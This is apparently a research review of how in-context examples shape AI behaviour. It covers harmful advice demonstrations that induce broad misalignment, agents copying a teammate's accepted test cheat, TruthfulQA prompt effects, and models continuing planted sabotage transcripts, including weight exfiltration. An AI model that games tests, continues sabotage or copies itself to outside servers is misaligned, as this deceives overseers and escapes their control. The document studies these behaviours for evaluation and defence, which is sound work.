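Liu and colleagues used ten draws for each topic, with no answer appearing in more than one draw. The gap was positive in every draw, ranging from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. Each draw produced only 64 answers per framing, so sampling noise alone could spread ten results over about 18 points. The 30-point spread for finance is wide enough to suggest that some example sets had stronger effects than others, but the 24-point spread for sports is less clear evidence of this.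 Whatever the cause, an evaluator who used a single draw could have reported a finance effect as small as 11 points or as large as 41.

### Unrelated questions and new layouts

Some of the 64 questions touch on money or physical risk, so a model could score badly just by repeating the advice it had read. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every question close to money, danger, medicine, crime or vulnerable users, which left 35. The gap on these was still 27.4 points for finance and 30.0 for sports, although 14 of the 35 questions showed no increase after finance advice and 13 showed none after sports advice. When they grouped similar questions into 16 families and weighted the families equally, the gaps were 27.9 points for finance and 27.0 for sports.

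Next, they tried 35 new questions and four new layouts, all chosen before the full run: Markdown headings, XML tags, JSON lines and a plain transcript. The gaps ranged from 51 to 68 points. The questions came from a collection written to bring out bad traits, so the higher rates do not mean that the new layouts have a stronger effect. Documents produced no misaligned answers in seven of the eight combinations of topic and layout. In the eighth, sports advice in the plain transcript, 11.4% of answers were misaligned.

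Misalignment rates also vary with the topic of the demonstrations. In earlier runs with one example set per topic, the share of coherent answers that were misaligned was 40.0% for risky finance advice, 27.0% for reckless sports advice, 16.3% for false beliefs and only 4.7% for bad medical advice. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice strongly misaligns models, so an evaluator can't assume that examples which cause misalignment in training will do the same in a prompt.

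### Which cue makes the model continue

The two framings differ in several ways at once. Liu and colleagues tested the differences one by one, using a single set of eight finance answers and 128 outputs for each version:

| How the prompt presented the answers | Broad misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with an empty response at the end | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a header | 0% |
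| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of assistant responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label presented the answers as mistakes or as someone else's cases. Documents had no effect by themselves, but they produced the highest rate when the prompt asked the model to continue in their style.

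To test whether the request alone could cause the misalignment, Liu and colleagues wrote a safe counterpart to each harmful answer, matched in length to within two words, and presented both kinds with and without the request. On the 35 unrelated questions, 54.3% of answers were misaligned for both topics when harmful documents came with the request, compared with 0% when safe documents did. Without the request, the only misaligned answer was one of the 70 that followed harmful sports documents.

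The misalignment therefore required both harmful content and an invitation to continue it. The harmful content did not have to consist of examples. A written description of a misaligned persona, with no examples, gave 68.8% for finance and 42.2% for sports on the full set of questions.

### Assistant turns, tool outputs and system messages

Chat models receive each message with a role attached, such as user, assistant or tool (the output of a program that the model has called). The demonstrations described so far were written out as text. Liu and colleagues also put the harmful answers into real assistant turns or real tool outputs, then ended with either a neutral message or a request to continue the pattern. They used the 35 newer questions and three draws, which gave 105 answers per condition:

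| Model and topic | Assistant turns, neutral | Assistant turns, continue | Tool outputs, neutral | Tool outputs, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the request almost equally often whether the harmful answers were in its own earlier turns or came from a tool. Grok followed it in the first case but hardly ever in the second, a difference of about 34 points for finance and 17 for sports. Neither difference passed the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple comparisons, but the test was weak because it treated the 35 questions as only seven independent groups.

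The rates in the neutral columns are surprisingly low. On the same questions, written-out demonstrations had given Gemini rates of 53% to 68%, but real assistant turns with the same kind of advice gave at most 4.8%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Real turns may make it clearer that the earlier exchange is over, or the wording of the neutral message may matter.

Harmful assistant turns can still make a model less safe. Dai and Patel also used real turns, and their examples raised compliance with harmful requests in some models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that, on ordinary tasks, a model's own earlier replies improve or worsen its later results, depending on the model and the task.

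A system message, which is written by the developer and normally takes priority over the user's messages, could cancel the effect in Gemini. In tests by Liu and colleagues, prompts that told the model to continue the harmful pattern, some with a fake claim of authority, gave rates of 40.0% to 56.2%. Adding a system message that marked the block as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to 0 out of 105 for both topics and both kinds of prompt. Gemini could still use the text, since in a separate test it extracted a code from the marked block in all 64 attempts. The message changed both the label on the text and the priority of the instructions, so it's unclear which change caused the drop. The study also didn't test attacks designed to get around the message.

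### Harmful documents that supply an answer

Harmful documents may still be unsafe to retrieve, even though the broad misalignment rate is near zero in the document framing. That rate covers only unrelated questions, and a document can supply the information a user seeks in a harmful request.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave five open models harmful questions along with Wikipedia articles. When one article contained the answer, the share of correct answers rose from 6.4% to 41.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.9% to 82.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and it also rose sharply in the other three models. Random harmless articles reduced the share to between 0.3% and 3.2%, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase. Articles on the right topic but without the answer raised the share slightly in two models and lowered it in three.

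Liu and colleagues' own retrieval test measured unsafe advice on the same topic as the documents. When the prompt presented the retrieved documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. When the prompt included a request to follow the documents' behaviour, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The spread to unrelated questions was much weaker in this test. Across the full set of questions, the finance documents with the request produced only seven misaligned answers, not a significant increase.

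### Models that showed no effect

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after either finance advice or false beliefs, in either framing. An evaluator who tested only these models would have concluded that the framing made no difference.

The tests were small, with 16 questions and 32 outputs for each condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, even if the outputs are independent. Gemini scored 40.6% in the same test, so the three models clearly lack an effect that large, but the test could have missed a weaker one. In larger runs, Grok 4.1 had gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs, while Kimi K2.5 had almost no gap for finance and 6.2 points for false beliefs. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the study's judge, so its result depends on how it scored its own answers.

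Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent difference in misalignment between the two framings, even with 128 examples. Many of the models refused or became incoherent. Qwen3-32B had the highest misalignment rates after 128 sports examples, at 9.6% for demonstrations and 7.7% for documents.

More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini either. With finance demonstrations, the rate was about 40% for two to eight examples, 27.4% for sixteen and 7.8% for sixty-four, as refusals became more common. With false beliefs, the rate did not clearly decline (16.1% for four examples and 12.7% for sixty-four). This differs from many-shot jailbreaking, where compliance grows with the number of examples.

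Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this comparison, so the finance decline could come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt. Length is a plausible cause, since *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment of fine-tuned Qwen models.

### Misaligned answers that the judge missed

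Two people labelled 320 answers from the main experiment without knowing which framing had produced them, and a third person settled their disagreements. They found 47 misaligned answers. The judge flagged 40 of these and wrongly flagged three others. By the human labels, the misalignment rates for finance were 31.3% after demonstrations and 0% after documents. For sports, they were 26.3% and 1.3%. The main gap between the two framings is therefore not a result of the judge's errors.

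The judge missed far more misaligned answers in the later experiments. One human reviewer checked 80 answers from the role, system-message and retrieval tests. All 14 that the judge had flagged were misaligned, but so were 20 that it had passed. Every missed answer came from a condition where the model was asked to continue the harmful pattern. The reviewer found no misaligned answers in the conditions with neutral wording or a protective system message.

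The human labelled all 11 sampled Gemini answers from the role experiment's "continue" conditions as misaligned, while the judge had flagged only two. The sample deliberately included borderline answers and ones the judge had excluded as incoherent, so the true rate was not necessarily near 100%. The judge had flagged about half of all answers in those conditions, so two out of 11 is unusually low. Still, all of the judge's errors in the sample were failures to flag misaligned answers, so the published rates for these conditions are probably too low.

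### Whether the model is only obeying an instruction

An obvious objection is that if a prompt contains reckless advice and asks the model to continue in that style, reckless answers may show only that the model follows instructions. Gupta and colleagues raise the same concern about misalignment research in general, because instruction-following and role-play can produce the same outputs as a harmful goal.

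Liu and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same result in the experiment with safe and harmful documents, since a model asked to continue a document should write text that is as safe or harmful as the document itself. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the objection. They also looked for an internal cause in GPT-OSS-20B and found a pattern of activity that accompanied the harmful continuation, but strengthening or weakening the pattern did not change the model's behaviour as it should have if the pattern were the cause.

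The objection is weaker against the main comparison, because the demonstrations in the four new layouts came with no request to imitate them and still produced gaps of more than 50 points. An empty response after eight reckless ones does seem to be an implied request, but that is a much looser sense of "instruction", and it covers any few-shot prompt. Grok's results also count against simple obedience, because the same explicit request worked with assistant turns and failed with tool outputs.

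Even if obedience explains most of the effect, the answers can still harm a user. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for example, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. But the objection does change how to interpret the experiments, which measure how far context determines a model's behaviour and give little evidence of a lasting harmful aim.

Harmful examples in a prompt are also a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more harmful answers to questions that the original model represented as closer to the training data (the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75). When the prompt instead contained eight openly evil answers to general questions, the correlation averaged +0.43, so more distant questions tended to get more harmful answers, though this varied widely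 between models. These examples are only roughly comparable to narrow financial advice.

### Interpreting rates of near 0% and about 30%

Broad misalignment is a propensity, so the relevant rate comes from whichever framing, document or demonstration, most resembles the system in use, not from an average of the two. A search tool that gives the model passages as labelled excerpts is closer to the document framing. A scaffold that combines old conversations and tool results into one transcript and leaves a blank for the next response is closer to the demonstration framing. If the system might do either, the evaluator should test both framings with the same answers and report both rates, along with the message roles, any closing instruction and the range across draws.

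A rate near 0% is also weak evidence about how a model will respond to prompts unlike those tested. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem after fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when a system message asked for the answers to those questions as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure training data.

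## Cheating by agents that see a teammate's accepted cheat

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the examples. Agents that work in teams also give each other examples, because each agent's finished work often goes into a file that the others read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one of those examples is a cheat. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and main analysis of each in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, where an "agent" is one model session, counted once per round. Of these, 16,129 used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

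The programming problems came from a benchmark that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) introduced in *ImpossibleBench*. In each problem, one of the visible tests is wrong, so correct code always fails it. In one case, a correct program returns 2 for a certain input, but the test expects 3. Vaid instructed agents not to bypass tests or write special cases for test inputs, and to write ABORT and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning 3 for that one input.

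### The shared record as a set of demonstrations

Agents in a team could open a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, an automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

Each entry works as a demonstration, like the agent logs described earlier, but here it also has a label. The labels are the wrong way round because the faulty test rejects every correct solution and accepts only cheats.

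### Cheating rates with an empty record

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that this difference came from one line in the team instructions, not from teamwork. The line, called the acceptance sentence here, told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Cheating occurred in 30 of 68 lone agents that received the sentence, and in 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it. In teams of 256, 2 of 159 agents cheated with an empty record.

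Other details of the set-up can change the baseline just as much. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by making the instructions stricter. With one altered test per task, the same model cheated on 2.9% of short programming problems and 76% of repairs to larger software projects. The 7% rate therefore applies only to one model, one set of problems and one set of instructions.

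Honest examples can also raise the rate of cheating. When the record contained six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, while none did when the record was empty. The agents may have learned from the failed submissions that honest work would not pass.

### One and three accepted cheats

Of the agents that saw a real teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents with only honest work in the record. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the example, because a large team with only honest work in its record was probably working on a problem where agents were less likely to cheat anyway. If each of 16 agents had a 33% chance of cheating, the chance that none of them would cheat is about 0.2%.

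Vaid removed this difficulty by planting the record and varying the number of accepted cheats in it, with 78 agents per condition:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase came from the first example. Seeing one cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 30 in gpt-5.6-luna, 62 in gpt-4.1 and 7 in gpt-5.6-terra. The 44% baseline for gpt-5.6-luna matches the rate for lone agents that received the acceptance sentence. The increase from that baseline was 52 percentage points, but it would have been 90 if measured from the 6% rate without that sentence.

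An accepted cheat in the record also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat. Zero cheats in 84 cases is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 4%, so this is strong evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less often than the OpenAI models under these instructions.

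Vaid's main pooled estimate is that seeing a teammate's accepted cheat multiplies an agent's odds of cheating by 119. A second method gave 63, but it included only models that cheated in at least one condition.

Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An evaluator who writes the example cheats by hand could therefore underestimate how easily cheating spreads.

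### Permission or a working method

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission to break the rule, or they may cheat because the record contains a working method. Several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna supplied one without the other:

| What the agent could read | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| The acceptance sentence alone | 30 of 68 (44%) |
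| A cheat, with no label and no acceptance sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat labelled accepted, without the sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A cheat labelled accepted, with the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them may not mean much. But the large differences show that each explanation accounts for part of the effect. The acceptance sentence raised cheating from 6% to 44% without describing how to cheat. Agents also copied an unlabelled cheat in 64% of cases, although nothing explicitly marked it as approved.

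Vaid also varied the cheat's status while keeping the cheat itself identical. The odds that an agent copied it were about 22 times as high when it was labelled "accepted" as when it was labelled rejected, had its acceptance reversed or had no label. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled rejected. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

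"Permission" may not be the best word for what the sentence and label convey, because an agent can also learn from them what earns a pass. That gives it an incentive to copy the cheat even if it knows that the rule still applies. Vaid's experiments don't separate permission from incentive. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance as grounds for copying, but such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour.

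The evidence from inside a model is also limited. Vaid trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when Llama-3.1-8B has been told that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed, seeing a teammate's accepted cheat scored 0.49 and seeing an unlabelled one scored 0.35. The 95% intervals overlap (0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47).

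Some agents may instead have taken the accepted code as evidence that the strange expected value was correct. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra. These drops are consistent with confusion causing some of the copying, though the note may also have reminded agents that passing the test meant cheating. gpt-5.6-luna still copied the cheat in 81% of cases with the note, so confusion explains little of its behaviour.

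### Cheating again on a new problem

Vaid tested whether the effect outlasts the first problem by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When both problems were in one conversation, 70% of agents that had started with an accepted cheat in the record cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). This suggests that the carry-over depends on what remains in the prompt. In a continuing conversation, the prompt still contains the teammate's cheat and usually the agent's own, so the agent still has examples of cheating in its prompt when it attempts the second problem. Passing on only the notes removed most of those examples.

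### Warnings from honest teammates

A warning can work as a counterexample, but its effect depends on where it appears and on the status of the cheat. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, an honest agent's message in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. A note in the record, above an honest agent's code, explained why that agent had aborted, but it had almost no effect (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 of 84).

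Labelling the cheat as accepted largely cancelled the benefit of a warning. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when it had no label. Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work. This advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because it varied the label and not whether the warning came before or after the acceptance.

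When the cheat had no label, a second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater in a record of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given no warning, 12 when given one, and 2 when given two.

### A different ordering of vendors

The contrast between Claude Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models does not carry over to a study with a different design. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats, while GPT-5.5 almost never did on its first attempt.

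They began by training small open models until they learned to cheat on programming tests. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, learned to add a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. Another, Gemma-3-12B, learned to end the test program early with a success signal. Hu and colleagues then gave other models three, five or ten of these submissions as references, all labelled as having passed. The table shows how often models cheated after reading submissions from the Qwen model:

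| Model | First attempt, 3 examples | First attempt, 10 examples | After test feedback, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

The last column covers only tasks on which the first attempt failed. It leaves out the cases in which Claude Opus 4.7 had already passed by cheating, so it can't be used to rank the models. It does show that GPT-5.5 sometimes adopts the cheat when its own code keeps failing.

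No model received other agents' cheats in both studies, and the designs differ in several ways that could affect the ordering:

- **Rules.** Vaid's instructions forbade cheating and told agents how to report an impossible task. The prompt that Hu and colleagues used contained no such rule, and it mentioned that the test software would load any extra files the agent wrote.
- **Examples.** Vaid's record contained a cheat for the problem the agent was working on. Hu and colleagues used submissions for other tasks, so the model had to apply the trick to a new one.
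- **Possible outcomes.** No honest solution could pass in Vaid's tests. Hu and colleagues used solvable problems and counted a cheat only if the code also failed a stricter test. A better programmer could therefore get a lower cheating rate simply by solving more problems.
- **Types of cheating.** Hu and colleagues counted three ways of tampering with the test software. They did not count answers written in for particular test inputs, which was the main kind of cheat in Vaid's example.

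The missing rule seems the most likely reason for the high rate in Claude Opus 4.7, since stricter instructions changed GPT-5's behaviour so much in *ImpossibleBench*. Progress between versions could also contribute, since Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7 in the same test. Neither study supports a general ranking of vendors.

How the cheat was presented also affected the rates, as it did for harmful advice in the previous section. Gemma's submissions often contained only the command to exit. Hu and colleagues passed this cheat through six successive Gemini agents, each of which read the previous agent's work. Later versions placed the command inside ordinary-looking code and added comments that justified it. With ten examples, Qwen3-235B copied Gemma's original submissions 15.6% of the time and the sixth Gemini agent's 87.1% of the time.

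### How far the results extend

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the effect varied even among these. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. On the other, none of the 3,055 agent submissions contained a cheat.

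The faulty tests also make cheating unusually likely to spread, for a reason that Hu and colleagues set out mathematically. Suppose that each agent reads *k* accepted submissions and that a small share *x* of all accepted submissions are cheats. The chance that an agent reads one cheat is then about *kx*. Let θ be the probability that such an agent cheats and passes, and *u* the probability that an agent passes without having read any cheats. The share of cheats in the next round is approximately

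$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x_t$$

Cheating spreads if *k*θ/*u* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If agents read five submissions and θ is 10%, this factor is 0.625 when honest agents pass 80% of the time and 2.5 when they pass 20% of the time. In Vaid's problems, honest code never passes, so every accepted submission is a cheat. A project with mostly sound tests should be less vulnerable to the spread of cheating. Hu and colleagues found some support for this when they asked agents to merge several candidate solutions. The merged code almost never contained a cheat if an honest candidate had also passed.

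Evidence from outside programming is less direct. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a purchasing assistant that had to follow an environmental regulation, although certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. When the audit risk and fine were low, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that a peer had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Telling models that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two of them, by 41 and 28 percentage points. Buying from the cheaper supplier requires no special method, so the peer's experience must have influenced the models in some way other than teaching them one. It could have signalled what was acceptable, but it also changed the expected cost of breaking the rule.

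Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so those experiments don't show how often one arises in real use. The team experiment with live records shows that planting is not necessary, at least with the acceptance sentence. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also describes a case in which OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, at first to pass messages and coordinate. The models later attacked outside companies' systems, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. This case shows that cooperative cheating can begin without a planted example, but not how often it does.

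### Testing an agent alone with an empty history

Testing a lone agent with an empty history measures its propensity to cheat only in that situation. Vaid's rate for gpt-4.1 was 9% with no cheats in the record. If 16 such agents worked on the same problem independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one cheated and its accepted code entered the record. Agents in the next round would cheat about 69% of the time on average, assuming a rate of 86% when the record contains a cheat and 9% when it doesn't. The true figure could be lower if cheating is concentrated on a few problems, but a team's rate could be several times the lone agent's rate.

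The problem may extend beyond cheating. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that groups of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less well. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Whether that result applies to a team depends on what the tested agents could read, such as a teammate's accepted cheat.

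An evaluator of agents meant for teams should therefore run the same tasks with an empty record, with honest accepted work, with an accepted cheat and with a rejected cheat. The conditions that show a cheat should each use several different ones, preferably written by agents. The evaluator should report the exact rule against cheating and any sentence about how the system accepts work. The test should also let agents revise their code after failing, because GPT-5.5 would have looked almost immune with ten examples and only one attempt.

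## Honesty and sabotage scores after false answers or earlier misconduct

False answers in a prompt can lower a model's honesty score, much as accepted cheats make agents more likely to cheat. A wrong answer is *deceptive* only if the model is trying to make someone believe something that it represents as false. The model may instead have learned a misconception from its training text or be copying errors from the prompt, so a lower score does not by itself show deception.

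### Six trivia questions before a truthfulness test

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers *imitative falsehoods*, because a model that predicts human text well will also predict human errors.

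The standard prompt puts six trivia questions and answers before the test question. Five of the answers are ordinary facts, such as the host city of the 1992 Olympics. The remaining question is "What is the square root of banana?", and its answer is "I have no comment."

Declining to answer counts as truthful in this test. Lin and colleagues define a truthful answer as one that asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. They therefore also scored whether each answer was informative. The largest GPT-3 model got these results with different text before the question:

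| Text before the question | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 23.4% | 5.5% |
| Six standard examples | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| Helpful preamble | 58.1% | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| Harmful preamble | 12.5% | 10.9% | 1.6% |

The banana example shows the model a phrase for declining, but only in response to a nonsensical question. GPT-3 sometimes copied the phrase, for instance when asked what happens if you cross paths with a white cat. But it rarely declined the questions about misconceptions (2.2% in the table).

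The helpful preamble adds an instruction to the trivia examples, presenting the answers as those of a professor who avoids common myths and has no comment unless completely certain. This nearly tripled the share of true answers from GPT-3, but almost all of the gain came from answers that gave no information. The share of false and informative answers fell from 79% to 42%.

The harmful preamble contains three questions answered in the style of a conspiracy theorist. It reduced the share of true and informative answers from 18.2% to 10.9%, so the false examples did more than make the model decline less often. Only the helpful preamble includes an instruction, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of good versus bad examples.

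The standard examples appear to make GPT-3 less truthful than no examples, but the choice of questions explains part of this difference. Lin and colleagues tested many of the questions on GPT-3 with the standard examples and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. On the 380 questions they didn't filter, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) was 0.284 with the standard examples and 0.315 without them, a difference that could easily be noise. On these questions, GPT-3 still scored 0.595 with the helpful preamble and 0.157 with the harmful one.

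### The same examples in evaluation software

Lin and colleagues called their test zero-shot because none of the six examples in the prompt came from TruthfulQA. It is a six-shot test under the more common definition. A Hugging Face leaderboard listed it as zero-shot, and Clémentine added a note that the testing software always inserted six examples, even when the user asked for none.

Aleph Alpha's newer *Source code for eval_framework.tasks.benchmarks.truthfulqa* stores the same six examples but uses none by default. If the user asks for fewer than six, the code takes them in order from the top of the list. The banana question is fourth, so going from three examples to four adds the only demonstration of declining to answer. One variant of the test offers "I do not know" as an answer, although the stored example declines with "I have no comment".

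The sample prompt in Inspect Evals' *TruthfulQA*, part of a collection from the UK AI Security Institute, has four options and no examples. EvalScope's *TruthfulQA* also uses multiple choice. This format mostly removes the problem of models declining to answer. However, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Lin and colleagues then made a new version. Two TruthfulQA scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same version, number of examples and options for declining.

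### Wrong labels and the middle layers

A model can also give a wrong answer when its internal processing partly favours the right one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied this with examples that were all mislabelled in a consistent way. For instance, every sports story in a set of news stories might be labelled "business". They tested 11 open models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 classification datasets.

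With 40 wrong examples, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than with 40 correct ones. The loss was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 when half were correct. GPT-J was copying the pattern in the wrong examples rather than just making more random errors. On tasks with more than two labels, the examples gave each class a specific wrong label, and GPT-J chose that label about twice as often with 40 examples as with none.

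To find where the errors arose, Halawi and colleagues used a method called the *logit lens*. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers *h*. Normally, the model turns only the last layer's numbers into word probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer ℓ:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

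LayerNorm rescales the numbers, the matrix *W*_U converts them into a score for every word, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

In GPT-J, the accuracy after correct and wrong examples was similar in the early layers, then diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table shows the average accuracy with all the layers and with the late ones switched off:

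| Model | Wrong labels, all layers | Wrong labels, late layers off | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at an earlier layer improved accuracy after wrong examples in all 11 models. But the standard errors in the table are about 1.5 points, so the gain is clear only for GPT-J. Even in that model, switching off the late layers recovered only 10 of the 28 points lost. The claim that the middle layers hold the right answer and the late layers replace it is therefore an exaggeration.

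Part of the cause was a few *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Using only a toy task, in which the examples might label vegetables as "sport", Halawi and colleagues picked five heads in GPT-J that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Switching these heads off closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap across the 14 real datasets and reduced accuracy only a little after correct examples. Switching off five random heads hardly helped.

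Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a film-review task and kept the assignment wrong. The middle layers had beaten chance with the original words, but did no better than chance with the letters. The ordinary meaning of the original words was therefore still influencing the model's intermediate answers. If the model had simply learned a new naming scheme, in which "positive" means negative, the choice of labels shouldn't have mattered.

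Liu found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, which reached a correct intermediate answer and then overwrote it with a false output. Copying earlier labels is enough to explain much of this effect, even if the effect may look like lying, and the task gave the models no reason to mislead anyone.

### Taking over a transcript of sabotage

The word "deception" fits better when a model continues a cover-up. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing things such as sabotaging research, accessing data without permission or copying a model's weights to an outside server. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether they looked realistic.

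Wang and colleagues cut each transcript shortly before one of its later acts of misconduct. They then gave the shortened transcript to the tested model as though the model had written the earlier assistant turns, and collected one more response. Claude Sonnet 4 graded whether this response continued the misconduct and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. Release date predicted the result better than model size did. Models admitted the earlier misconduct much less often. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest admission rate, at about 48%, compared with 38% for Haiku 4.5 and 17% for Sonnet 4.5, and most models were below 10%. A model could therefore pass the main test by returning to the user's task without mentioning the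 earlier sabotage.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a related tendency in the system card (its safety report) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic found that when Opus 4 believed it had already started copying itself to an outside server, it generally continued. Anthropic described this as excessive deference to a past instance of the model.

These rates don't show how often a model would start such behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab, without planting any earlier misconduct. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, though one of the models, Sonnet 4.5, continued the misconduct about 24% of the time in the transcript test. The tasks and grading differed, so the gap doesn't measure the transcripts' effect. To measure that, an evaluator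 would need to run the same tasks with an honest history of similar length.

### Whether the models recognised the planted turns

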